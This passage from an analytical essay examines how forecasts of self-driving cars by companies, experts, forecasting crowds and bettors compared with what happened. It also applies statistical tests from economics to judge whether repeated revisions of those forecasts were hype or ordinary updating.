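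Part of that movement comes from changes in what he was forecasting. But three times, in almost the same words, he predicted a car whose owner can fall asleep and wake up at the destination. In 2014 he said it would arrive in 2019 or 2020, in 2017 he said 2019, and in April 2025 he said 2025. Over those ten and a half years, his predicted date moved five or six years later.

Most of the missed forecasts were far off. Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), an article about Rodney Brooks's scorecard, reports that Musk missed both dates he gave in September 2015, one for readiness and one for approval. In April 2025 Musk predicted millions of fully autonomous Teslas in the second half of 2026, and service in dozens of major cities by the end of that year. Tesla's service in Texas and Florida that autumn was far smaller than either forecast.

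Musk did better at predicting small events a few months away. In January 2025 he said Tesla would start a paid, unsupervised service in Austin that June, and it opened on time, but with supervision. He said a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer on 28 June 2025, and one did. Cybercab production began in April 2026, as he had forecast that January, though very slowly.

It isn't clear how far Musk believed his own dates. In July 2023 he said that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again. Investors had sued Tesla that February for securities fraud, claiming that its timelines were misleading. A judge dismissed the case in September 2024, though the investors could file again. The judge accepted Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism. If they were, they are closer to advertising than to forecasts, and arguably should be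 left out of the chart.

Without Tesla, the median date in Agrawal and colleagues' sample is still 2021 for both the forecasts made in 2016 and those made in 2017. For forecasts made in 2019, it rises from 2020.5 to 2022.5, though only two companies remain. Musk's forecasts therefore had little effect on the median at the height of the boom, but they may obscure some of the reversal that followed.

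### How many deadlines companies missed

In September 2022, Agrawal and colleagues marked 23 of their 36 company forecasts as unrealised. The other 13 were not successes. Twelve had arrival years of 2022 or later, and the reviewers left one unmarked although its date had passed. That was a forecast from Renault-Nissan and Microsoft of self-driving city taxis in 2020. The 23 include two forecasts for 2022, from BMW and Ford, although the year had three months left. Of the 22 forecasts whose arrival year had ended, the reviewers marked 21 as unrealised and may have overlooked the other.

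A few of these verdicts are harsh. The reviewers coded Fields's 2015 forecast as self-driving cars being "available in pre-defined areas" by 2020, from Ford or any other company. Waymo's Phoenix service fitted that description by October 2020, so the forecast was wrong only if "available" means for sale. If "available" is read generously to include ride services, Intel's 2012 forecast that driverless cars would be available within ten years was also right. A forecast about the whole industry comes true as soon as one company succeeds, so it is much easier to fulfil than a company's promise about its own product.

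Other missed forecasts were for Level 3 cars, which were not far behind schedule. Honda and Mercedes-Benz had both given 2020 as the date for these cars, and McKinsey reported in its 2021 survey that regulators had approved the first Level 3 systems for traffic jams.

Brooks (2023) provides a further check with a chart of the dates that industry executives were giving for self-driving cars as of March 2017. Each January he updates it to show which dates have passed. None of the predictions had come true by 2024, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who summarises the latest scorecard. Brooks is a declared sceptic and grades the predictions himself, but the list was fixed in advance, so he cannot have chosen predictions because they failed.

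The press made some of the most extreme forecasts. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a 2016 *Business Insider* claim that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020. Carmakers usually promised far less, and they missed those targets too. Volvo planned to have 100 self-driving cars on the road by the end of 2017 but then scaled the project back, as Jalopnik notes.

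The companies missed their targets by years, which a count of misses doesn't show. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public three years after Brin's target of 2017. Cruise set a two-year target in 2017 but took about five years to start a commercial service, which never reached the planned scale. Musk promised Tesla robotaxis for the following year, but Tesla took almost seven years to run them without an employee aboard. Ford never launched the car it had promised for 2021.

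## What surveys, forecasting crowds and bettors said

Companies had cars and shares to sell, so their forecasts may reflect what they wanted investors to believe. Academics, amateur forecasters and people betting their own money had less reason to exaggerate. If their forecasts were also much too early, salesmanship can explain only part of the error.

### Experts on cars and on machine learning

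In *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems*, Steven Underwood of the University of Michigan-Dearborn surveyed twenty experts in robotics, cars and transport engineering. Most came from the car industry, so they had a stake in the subject, but they were not announcing products. Underwood used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers questions several times and sees an anonymous summary of everyone's answers between rounds. The panel completed three rounds in about a year, finishing in 2014. Each expert named the year they expected a system to reach the American market.

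| System | Level | Median answer | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed shuttle on a closed campus | 4 | 2016 | 2015–2017 |
| Freeway driving, with the driver as backup | 3 | 2018 | 2017–2019 |
| Freeway driving, with no backup needed | 4 | 2019 | 2018–2022 |
| Freeways and surface streets, with no backup needed | 4 | 2025 | 2024–2028 |
| All roads and conditions, for example as a robotic taxi | 5 | 2030 | 2025–2035 |

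The panel's forecast for freeways was much too early. No carmaker sold a car by 2019 that let its owner ignore the road from entrance to exit, and the first Level 3 systems that regulators approved, around 2021, were for traffic jams. The 2025 forecast for surface streets was more accurate. By then Waymo was driving passengers around several cities with nobody at the wheel. But Underwood had described a car that left the person in the driver's seat free to do other things, and at the end of 2026 no private buyer can get one that does this in an ordinary city.

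The experts could also answer "never", and across all the systems they did so nine times in the first round and once in the last. Underwood takes this as a sign of growing confidence in the technology. It could equally show doubters giving way to the majority, since the Delphi method is meant to promote consensus as well as measure it.

Underwood then put the same questions to more than 200 people at a symposium on automated vehicles in San Francisco. Their median forecasts matched the panel's for surface streets and for Level 5, and were one or two years later for shuttles and freeways. He had shown them the panel's answers beforehand, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

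Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people, or 21%, replied. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do a truck driver's job by 2027.

Grace and colleagues asked when automating the job would become feasible, not when hauliers would stop hiring drivers, so a truck could fulfil the forecast even if hardly anyone had bought it. The 2027 date is a median in the sense that the researchers thought feasibility as likely to come before it as after. Underwood's medians are only the middle of the answers given, so a miss would be weaker evidence against the researchers than against Underwood's respondents. Industry executives in McKinsey's most recent survey gave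 a later date, 2032, but they were estimating when driverless trucks would become commercially viable, which is a harder test than feasibility.

The researchers agreed unusually closely about trucks. Those with first degrees from North America expected automated shop assistants ten years later than those who had studied in Asia, but for truck drivers the gap was less than half a year. Both groups expected automated truck drivers in ten to eleven years, and Europeans expected them in about thirteen. This agreement may reflect real knowledge of the problem. It may also mean that the researchers, most of whom did not work on vehicles, had read the same news about them.

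### The gap between companies and researchers

Agrawal and colleagues also compared the horizons that research and government sources gave for commercial availability with those that companies gave:

| Source and type of car | Forecasts | Median horizon (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Research and government, all levels | 27 | 6 |
| Research and government, Level 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Research and government, Level 4 | 7 | 5 |
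| Research and government, "Level 4 or 5" | 9 | 4 |
| Research and government, Level 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Companies, private cars | 20 | 4.5 |
| Companies, ride-hailing, taxis and delivery | 10 | 3.5 |

Overall, researchers and officials put self-driving cars 1.5 to 2.5 years further off than companies did. Nearly all of that gap comes from forecasts of Level 5 cars. For every other kind of car, their median horizon was four or five years, about the same as the companies'. Researchers were more cautious mainly because some of them were forecasting Level 5, which is much harder to build.

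The six-year figure is also somewhat low, because it includes the early ends of ranges, and the late ends of those ranges had a median of ten years. Correcting for this and for the unsystematic company sample would probably not show that the researchers were sceptics. A five-year horizon from 2015 gives 2020, the date the carmakers were using.

Forecasts of how common the cars would become were less accurate. Most forecasts of automated cars' share of all vehicles on the road were 10–25% by 2030 and more than half by 2050, and nearly all concerned Level 4 or 5. The United States has roughly 280 million vehicles, so even the bottom of the 2030 range would mean about 28 million automated cars. In the autumn of 2026, Waymo's fleet and Tesla's Texas fleet together had about 5,300 driverless cars, and would have to grow about five thousandfold in four years to reach that number. A 2017 forecast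 in the same collection was that Level 5 cars would account for 95% of use by 2031.

These errors matter for the question of motive because researchers and public agencies made many of the market-share forecasts. Several of these forecasters probably started from a company's launch date and applied a standard adoption curve. If so, the company's optimism passed into the research literature even though no one there meant to promote a product.

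In *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe*, Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 academic papers, reports and media articles for the European Commission's research centre and observed that studies from before 2019 were more optimistic about Levels 4 and 5 than recent ones. They give no figure for the difference, but their examples roughly fit. The sources they call optimistic, which forecast Level 4 by 2025 and Level 5 by the mid-2030s, date from 2015 to 2019. The sceptical ones, which cast doubt on Level 5 arriving before 2050, date from 2020 and 2021. The review by Agrawal and colleagues is one of the 28 sources, so the two reviews are not fully independent.

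Duboz and colleagues also interviewed seven experts in May and June 2023, five of whom worked for companies. Five of the seven thought Level 5 would still be unavailable in 2050, and one suggested 2045. Nine years earlier, Underwood's panel had forecast it for 2030, so the typical expert's date had moved later by more than two years for every year that passed. The comparison is rough, since these were different people, few in number and talking about Europe rather than the United States. But the experts of 2023 were far more pessimistic than those of 2014 despite having at least as strong a commercial motive for optimism, so that motive cannot explain the change.

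### Forecasting crowds

Metaculus is a website that scores volunteers' forecasts for accuracy. An early question there about driverless cars, *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015), opened on 31 December 2015, ten days after Electrek reported Elon Musk's forecast of full autonomy in two years. Forecasting closed on 1 March 2016. The 198 participants gave the event a 35% chance, and Metaculus resolved the question as "no" in January 2018.

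The crowd thought Musk was more likely wrong than right, which was better judgment than many headlines of the time. Events given a 35% chance should fail to happen about two times in three, so one "no" is unremarkable. But 35% still looks high, because the event was not close to happening. Nearly three more years passed before Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public, and then only in parts of a single metropolitan area.

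Anthony (2017), in *In what year will half of new cars sold in the US*, asked forecasters when fully autonomous cars would reach that share. Forecasting closed at the start of 2020, almost two years after Uber's fatal crash and after several companies had pushed back or dropped their dates. The 242 forecasters had a median date of December 2031. Americans buy around 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, so the forecast implies annual sales of about eight million autonomous ones. Industry executives in McKinsey's latest survey did not expect private cars with Level 4 city driving to be available at all until 2032, after the forecasters' median date for half of sales.

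The crowd has been optimistic about Level 5 as well. In Metaculus' *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed*, 193 forecasters gave a median date of June 2030 for a Level 5 car to go on sale, with a 25% chance that it would come by October 2026 and a 25% chance that it would come after July 2037. Around September 2025, a link beside zavaindar's question showed a median of August 2029 from 216 forecasters. The June 2030 median was recorded on an unknown date, probably before the August 2029 one, since fewer people had taken part.

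If that order is right, the median date moved ten months earlier as more people joined, which put it less than four years away. Most of the European experts in 2023 did not expect Level 5 within 27 years. The Metaculus forecasters were not selling cars, but they were still far more optimistic than people who work on them. Some of the gap may come from how strictly each group reads "Level 5". Forecasters who think Metaculus would count a very capable car with a few limits as Level 5 could reasonably give an earlier date.

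Questions with short deadlines test a different skill from long-range forecasts. Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, ran two tournaments with the Wharton School on new vehicle technology. *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (Kapoor and MacDuffie, 2017) reports the results for 2016, when four of the 13 questions concerned driverless cars.

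The crowd was too pessimistic at first on two of the four questions. For about six weeks it thought that no state was likely to pass a law allowing autonomous vehicles on its roads by the end of the year, but California did so on 29 September. It also expected Tesla to release software that could take a highway exit no earlier than 2017, but Tesla released it on 21 September. The crowd correctly doubted that an Uber car would have an accident with a passenger aboard before the new year. Its estimate of the chance that Google would announce public testing by then moved between about 30% and 50% before falling. Google made the announcement in April 2017, after the deadline.

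The following year the crowd leaned the other way. Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, describe a tournament that ran from July 2017 to August 2018 and drew nearly 1,600 people. They judge that forecasters began optimistic on six of the eight driverless questions. Three of the eight had little to do with cars on the road: a lawsuit between Waymo and Uber, a bill in Congress, and the number of programmers copying Baidu's driving software. The other five make a better test:

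| Question | Early forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will Waymo open a driverless service to the public before July 2018? | About 75% | Yes, in March |
| Will General Motors test a self-driving car in New York City before April 2018? | About 70% | No |
| How many companies will hold California permits for testing without a driver on 1 July 2018? | One to three (about 70%) | None |
| How many accident reports involving self-driving cars will California receive in the first half of 2018? | Fewer than ten (90% at its peak) | 26 |
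| Will Audi sell or lease a car with its Level 3 traffic-jam system before 20 July 2018? | Near zero | No |

The crowd was too optimistic at first about three of these five and corrected itself as news came in. It correctly remained doubtful about Audi, even though Audi was the first carmaker to promise such a system for a particular model.

<br>

The Waymo question looks like the crowd's worst mistake. The forecast fell from about 75% in November 2017 to around 40% in December and then to 15%, where it stayed until Good Judgment resolved the question as "yes" on 13 March 2018. A reader could conclude that the crowd had become too sceptical just as driverless taxis arrived.

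But Good Judgment's criteria were easy to meet. Rides for members of Waymo's Early Rider Program counted as a service open to the public, even though Waymo chose the members. A safety operator could also be in the car, but not in the driver's seat. The general public could not get rides with nobody at the wheel until October 2020. Forecasters who gave a 15% chance to a taxi that anyone could hail and that had no safety operator therefore lost points even though their forecast was good.

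The 15% figure also didn't reflect a typical forecaster's view. Kapoor and colleagues report that almost everyone was more than 80% confident of either "yes" or "no". They attribute the "no" answers to worries about liability and public mistrust. The same split would also appear if people agreed about Waymo's progress but disagreed about what would count as a "yes".

### Bets on ten cities

Early in 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen similar bets because nearly everyone he spoke to disagreed with him. He gave the ten-city outcome a 60% chance in April 2016, 50–60% in mid-2017 and less than 50% by 2018.

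He lost, because by July 2023 only Phoenix clearly met the standard. In San Francisco, Waymo and Cruise still kept people on waiting lists. The same event decided nearly all of the dozen lost bets, so they amount to roughly one forecast, which gave a 60% chance to something that did not happen.

Christiano had spent ten to twenty hours learning about the field and an hour or two on the forecast itself. Looking back, he thought that he should have said 30–40%. He also argued that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because the technology and the rules were by then good enough for deployment, and the pandemic had set ride-hailing back. The result alone doesn't support him on that point. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so that lower scores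 are better:

| Chance given to ten cities by July 2023 | Score |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 |
| 35% | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.01 |

By this measure, the person who said 10% did best. But when forecasts are scored on a single event, the most extreme one in the right direction always scores best, so the length of the delay is more informative than the score. Reaching ten cities took about ten years from the date of the bet instead of seven. Someone who in 2016 expected that to happen around 2026, and was properly unsure of the date, could well have put the chance of it happening by 2023 at 25 or 30%.

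In July 2023, Christiano gave a new median forecast of two and a half years, or January 2026, for a self-driving service that the public could hail in ten of the 50 largest American cities. For a stricter version, in which the service had to cover more than half the commutes in each city, he said three and a half years. He had first posted two years and two and a half years, but raised both figures within a minute and told readers to take this as a sign of how stable they were.

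Waymo carried driverless passengers in five metropolitan areas in November 2025, about half the number the easier version required. By autumn 2026 it was in 13 to 15 cities, though some had only just opened to everyone. It probably reached Christiano's ten-city mark some time in 2026, less than a year after his median date. That is a good result for a median, and much better than his result in 2016. He still knew the field only from public announcements, but by 2023 he could watch a working service expand.

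In January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a sceptic, published a list of dates before which he thought various developments would not happen. He put driverless taxis with fixed pick-up points in ten major American cities no earlier than 2025, and that limit held. He put driverless taxis that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere they liked, even if only within a restricted part of one major city, no earlier than 2032. On an ordinary reading, Waymo was doing this in San Francisco by 2025, so that date was at least seven years too late. The executives' dates that Brooks reviews in his scorecard each January were too early.

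### Whether the experts were too optimistic

Christiano rejects the common story that everyone was wildly optimistic. Almost everyone he talked to in technology and academia thought 50% was too high for his ten cities, and the three people he met who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. He attributes the story to high valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk. He points out that investors can value a company highly without expecting it to succeed. If a firm would be worth $100 billion with working driverless taxis and nothing without them, a 10% chance of success makes it worth $10 billion.

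His evidence has an advantage over surveys because people backed their opinions with money. But he was recalling conversations from up to seven years earlier, and three engineers are too few to represent the industry. People only had to think the chance was below 50% to accept an even bet against him, so the bets do not show how far below 50% their estimates were.

Underwood's panel gives Christiano some support. The experts treated a robotic taxi as a Level 5 product, and at least three-quarters of them expected it in 2025 or later. They would presumably have bet against taxis in ten cities by mid-2023, as Christiano's acquaintances did. If a taxi that serves only certain districts counts, the experts were too pessimistic, because Waymo opened one to the public ten years before their median date.

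The surveys on other products are evidence against his view. The same experts expected private cars to drive themselves on freeways by 2019. In the sources that Agrawal and colleagues reviewed, researchers expected Level 4 cars about as soon as the companies did, and the usual forecast was that tens of millions of automated cars would be on American roads in 2030. Waymo's large vehicle orders in 2018 suggest that at least some people in the industry were hopeful about taxis too.

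Many experts rightly doubted that driverless taxis would spread quickly, but they were too optimistic about privately owned cars. They also mostly had the order of arrival wrong. Underwood's panel expected freeway driving in private cars first and the robotic taxi last, more than a decade later. Taxis came first because an operator can choose the streets, maintain the sensors and keep staff on call to help a car that gets stuck, none of which a carmaker can easily do for a car it has sold.

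## How to tell hype from ordinary revision

Forecasts are hype when they shorten by more than the evidence supports and later reverse. A date can slip every year without anyone having made a mistake. Many forecasters moved their dates for driverless cars later after 2017, but this alone doesn't prove that the earlier dates were hype, though people often treat it as proof. To tell hype from ordinary revision, we need to compare the forecasts with how a rational forecaster's numbers should move. That standard is well understood, but most of the driverless forecasts aren't good enough for the comparison.

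### Why a rational forecaster's date can slip every year

The basic rule is conservation of expected evidence, which follows from the definition of probability. A forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. For an event H and a possible observation E:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

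Suppose a forecaster gives driverless taxis a 50% chance of opening in some city by a deadline, and thinks a trial there has an 80% chance of going well. If success would raise the forecast to 55%, failure has to lower it to 30%, because 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 30 = 50. *Conservation of expected evidence*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, explains that the size of each possible change matters as well as its direction, so a likely small rise has to balance an unlikely large fall. Anyone who expects their probability to be lower next year should therefore lower it now.

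This rule doesn't apply to median dates. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year from January 2016, the chance that it still hasn't happened falls to half after about 6.6 years, so the median date is around the middle of 2022. If 2016 passes without the event, the yearly chance is still 10% and the median wait is still about 6.6 years, so the median date is now around the middle of 2023. It moves a year later for every year in which the event doesn't happen.

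The forecaster can predict this. In January 2016 they know there is a 90% chance that their median date will be a year later by January 2017, and a 10% chance that the event will happen first. On average, the median date moves about 0.3 years later. The mean date has no predictable drift. It starts 9.5 years away and moves one year later in the 90% case and nine years earlier in the 10% case, and these average to zero. But hardly anyone publishes a mean date. And people study forecasts of an unfinished technology while they are still waiting for it, so they see only the 90% case.

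Real forecasters also don't know the yearly chance of success, which makes the rational slip in their forecasts larger. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains a method that the researcher Tom Davidson devised for AGI. Davidson treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, so each failed year is a reason to lower the estimate of that chance. How fast the estimate falls depends on how sure the forecaster was at the start, which Davidson expresses as a number of "virtual successes". After 100 failed years, an estimate that started at 1 in 100 falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten.

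With one virtual success, Davidson's method moves the median date two years later for each year that passes without success. If the chance of success in the first year is 1 in 10, the median wait is nine years. After one failed year, the chance falls to 1 in 11 and the median wait becomes ten years, so the median date moves from year 9 to year 11. By this standard, the experts' forecasts for Level 5 cars look more reasonable. Their typical date slipped by a little over two years per year between 2014 and 2023, which is close to what Davidson's method would produce if the only bad news were the lack of a car.

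At the other extreme, the date needn't slip at all. A forecaster who is confident that something will happen in 2020, because a firm has a detailed schedule, learns almost nothing when it hasn't happened by 2016. How far a date should slip depends on how widely the forecaster spreads their probabilities over the years, and people who gave dates for driverless cars almost never stated that spread.

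The passing of time alone cannot move a median date earlier. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, a forecaster needs good news even to keep the same date. In both 2013 and 2016, carmakers named years close to 2020. If those had been median dates, the implied yearly chance of arrival would have risen from about 9% to about 16%. Engineers did make progress in those years, and much of the argument about hype is over whether they made enough to justify that rise.

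### What the clock explains in Christiano's forecasts

Paul Christiano's bet on driverless taxis in ten American cities gives a rare chance to compare a forecaster with the constant-chance case, because he stated probabilities. With a constant rate, the chance that the event happens before the deadline is:

chance = 1 − e^(−rate × years left)

Christiano gave 60% in April 2016, when 7.25 years were left, which implies a rate of about 0.126 a year. At that rate, with no news, the probability falls to 53% in mid-2017 and 47% in mid-2018. In *Self driving car bets* (2023), he recalls having said 50–60% in mid-2017 and less than 50% by 2018. The shorter time left can by itself account for nearly all of that fall, so it probably doesn't reflect a loss of faith in the technology. The match is loose, though, because he was recalling rounded figures years later.

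The constant-chance formula has an obvious flaw here. In April 2016 no company was offering driverless rides to the public in even one city, so the chance of ten cities by that December was practically zero. A rollout has stages. Suppose that there were three, such as a car that works, a public service in one city and an expansion to nine more, and that each had the same constant rate of completion. If we set that rate so that the forecast again starts at 60%, later forecasts depend heavily on what the forecaster can see:

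| What the forecaster assumes and sees | Mid-2017 | Mid-2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant chance, ten cities not reached | 53% | 47% |
| Three stages, ten cities not reached, progress hidden | 59% | 57% |
| Three stages, none complete | 47% | 36% |
| Three stages, one complete | 73% | 63% |

If the forecaster knows only that there are not yet ten cities, the probability should barely fall, since nobody expected ten so soon. If they can see that even the first stage is unfinished, the probability should fall faster than under a constant chance. By March 2018 Waymo was giving selected members of the public rides with nobody in the driver's seat. A forecaster should have been at about 63% if they counted that as a completed stage, and at 36% if they didn't. Christiano's figure lies between the two. His figures are compatible with ordinary revision, but they can't establish it.

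The number of stages was also uncertain. A commenter on Christiano's post observed that people often solve what everyone thought was the main obstacle and then discover many smaller ones. Each newly discovered stage is a legitimate reason to move the forecast date later.

His 2023 forecast is easier to interpret. The 2016 rate implies a median wait of 5.5 years, or a median date in the autumn of 2021. With no news, his median date in July 2023 would have been the end of 2028. Instead he said January 2026, for a slightly harder version of the question that counted only the 50 largest cities. His date had slipped by more than four years even though the news, on balance, had been good. His expected wait had fallen from 5.5 years to 2.5 because a driverless service was now running in Phoenix.

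### Three tests for a series of forecasts

Economists have studied these questions for decades using forecasts of inflation and growth. These forecasts are useful because many people predict the same number repeatedly and then learn the answer. Three of the economists' tests could in principle apply to driverless cars.

The oldest method uses the correlation between successive revisions. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, studied successive forecasts of a single event, such as inflation in a given year. If a forecaster uses all the available information, each revision reflects only fresh news and should be uncorrelated with the one before it. A positive correlation means the forecaster is still incorporating old news, while a negative one suggests the forecaster overreacted and then partly reversed the change. Nordhaus found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts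 of the economy, energy use and oil prices.

Median dates move later each year just because time passes, so the average revision has to be subtracted before this test is applied to dates. Otherwise, an ordinary slip will look like slow learning. The test can also misclassify a slow boom as slow learning, because it detects hype only when the reversal comes quickly. If a date moves a year closer three times in a row and then a year further away three times in a row, that is hype, but the correlation between successive revisions is +0.67 because the direction changes only once.

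Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compared revisions with what eventually happened:

outcome − forecast = c + β × (forecast − previous forecast) + error

If forecasts are efficient, c and β are both zero. A positive β means that forecasters moved in the right direction but not far enough, and a negative β means that they moved too far. For American inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, the estimate of β was 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. When the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation later exceeded the new forecast by about 1.2 points more than usual. In the model used for this estimate, that means forecasters gave new information less than half the weight it deserved.

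Coibion and Gorodnichenko discuss a second explanation for a positive β. Professional forecasters may know more than their forecasts show, but revise them slowly so that they seem consistent to clients. The algebra is the same in both cases. A chief executive who privately doubts a launch date but keeps it for the sake of investors would produce the same pattern in the data as one who had ignored the bad news.

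The third test needs probabilities instead of dates. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much a forecaster's probability p moves with how much uncertainty it resolves:

movement = sum of (each change in p)²

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Over many questions, a rational forecaster's movement equals, on average, the fall in uncertainty. No uncertainty is left once the answer is known, so total movement should average p × (1 − p), where p is the starting probability.

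For example, Good Judgment asked whether Waymo would open a driverless service by July 2018. The crowd's forecast fell from about 75% to 40%, then to 15%, and the answer was "yes". The movement, which is the sum of the squared changes including the final one to 100%, was 0.35² + 0.25² + 0.85² = 0.91. The starting uncertainty was 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19, so the crowd moved almost five times as much as a rational forecaster would on average.

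Movement of five times the average isn't enough to show hype. Movement can't be negative, so it can be that large no more than about a fifth of the time, but a fifth of the time isn't rare. Most of the total also comes from the last jump, which was due in large part to the question's lenient criteria.

Too little movement on one question proves even less. Someone who started at 60% in April 2016, followed the constant-chance formula each year and lost in July 2023 would have a total movement of about 0.05, against a starting uncertainty of 0.24. They would look stubborn despite having done nothing wrong. In the 60% of cases where the ten-city target is met in time, the forecast jumps to 100%, which raises the average movement across all cases to 0.24.

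The test works well with enough questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved about 20% more than the drop in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. In a large sports-betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal after the two researchers removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

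They also prove that the test can't work on dates alone. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, which limits how much it can rationally move, but an expected date has no such limit. A forecaster whose expected date moves from 2020 to 2040 and back could be rational if they had always thought 2150 was possible. To judge them, we would have to know how uncertain they were at each point.

The table sets out what each kind of behaviour should produce. In herding, forecasters copy each other instead of relying on their own evidence.

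| Behaviour | Successive revisions | β | Movement against uncertainty | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational revision | Uncorrelated | Zero | Equal on average | Median dates may still drift later |
| Underreaction | Positive correlation | Positive | Too little | Repeated small steps in one direction |
| Herding | Usually positive | Usually positive | Usually too little | Forecasters differ from each other by much less than they miss by |
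| Hype | Negative if it reverses quickly, positive if slowly | Negative | Too much | Dates come closer, then retreat |
| Company targets | Mostly no revision, then a slip near the deadline | Hard to interpret, but c is positive | No probabilities to test | Nearly every miss is late |

People can also show more than one of these patterns at once. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If forecasters of driverless cars did the same, they would have pulled their dates closer after each promising demonstration, then pushed them back too slowly once serious obstacles were clear. A test that averages over the whole period could miss both errors because they could offset each other.

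A group's average forecast can also react to news differently from its members' forecasts. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual professional forecasters typically overreact while their average underreacts. The economist Jeff Fuhrer finds that individuals underreact too. How individuals react is disputed even for economic forecasts, where the data are far better than for driverless cars, so a yearly median for the car industry is a poor guide to how any one person in it was thinking.

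### What happens when the tests meet the driverless forecasts

The median dates companies gave each year from 2012 to 2017 were 2022, 2020, 2022, 2019, 2019.5 and 2020.5. The revisions are −2, +2, −3, +0.5 and +1, and the correlation between successive ones is about −0.7. By Nordhaus's test this looks like overreaction followed by reversal, but five revisions make only four pairs, too few for a correlation weaker than about 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level.

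A larger sample built in the same way would not fix the problem, because different companies spoke each year. Suppose that the industry's real expectation never changed, and that each year's median equals that expectation plus a random error that depends on who happened to give a date. If the errors are independent and have variance σ²:

revision = this year's error − last year's error

variance of a revision = 2σ²

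covariance of successive revisions = −σ²

correlation = −σ² / 2σ² = −0.5

If more optimists happen to give forecasts one year, the median date moves earlier, then moves back the next year. The series shows a strong reversal even though nobody has changed their mind. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's β is also −0.5 in this case, because an error that makes this year's date too early also makes the eventual miss too large. Two of the three tests would therefore indicate hype when the data are pure noise. A correlation of −0.7 from four pairs can't be distinguished from such noise.

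Following one speaker avoids this turnover. Elon Musk's twelve dates for full autonomy between 2014 and 2026 give ten pairs of successive revisions, with a correlation of about +0.4. This suggests underreaction, the opposite of what the company medians suggest, but ten pairs are again too few to rule out chance. Musk also made his statements at irregular intervals and described slightly different products. Most of the other companies that Alexander Hars and Agrawal and colleagues followed have only one revision each, so they provide no pairs.

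Economists usually have much more data. Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, examined about 1,200 adjustments by four major forecasters and their consensus over five years. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England paper on British inflation, uses about 23 monthly forecasts for each of seven events. When such series are short, Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, suggests pooling several events for a more powerful test. For driverless cars, that would mean combining forecasts for taxis, trucks and private cars, but the same news affected all three, so pooling adds less information than the number of forecasts suggests.

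Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test also requires an outcome to compare with each forecast. Nobody knows how wrong the forecasts of Level 5 cars were, because no such car exists. Leaving out these unresolved forecasts would remove the ones with the largest errors and make the forecasters look more accurate than they were.

As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin's test requires a total movement of at least three across all the questions. A rational forecaster's movement on one question averages at most 0.25, so the test needs at least twelve resolved questions, and more if the starting forecasts were far from 50%. Good Judgment's two tournaments included exactly twelve questions about driverless cars, but three of those had little to do with cars on the road. The test also requires the full history of each forecast, and the published summaries give only a few readings. AGI forecasters have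 left better records of how their forecasts changed. For instance, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists one forecaster's median dates over several years.

The formal tests therefore can't settle whether the driverless forecasts were hype, but simpler facts help more. Companies' dates came only slightly closer during the boom, if at all, so there was little shortening to reverse. Tesla is the clearest exception, since Musk first brought his date closer and then repeatedly moved it later. The rest of the industry's record looks most like the last row of the table, where dates are too early from the start, stay roughly the same, and then slip or vanish as the deadline approaches.

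### Why dozens of forecasts amount to about one case

Agrawal and colleagues' sample had 22 company forecasts whose target year had ended, and they marked 21 as unrealised. If these had been independent forecasts, each giving an honest median date with an even chance of coming true in time, the probability of at least 21 misses would be about 1 in 180,000. If the forecasts were independent, bias would be the only reasonable explanation.

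But the forecasts weren't independent. If all 22 had depended entirely on one question, such as how soon software could cope with unusual situations on the road, they would have come true or failed together. The odds of 22 misses would then be 1 in 2. For anything in between, statisticians use the effective number of independent forecasts, where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

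effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

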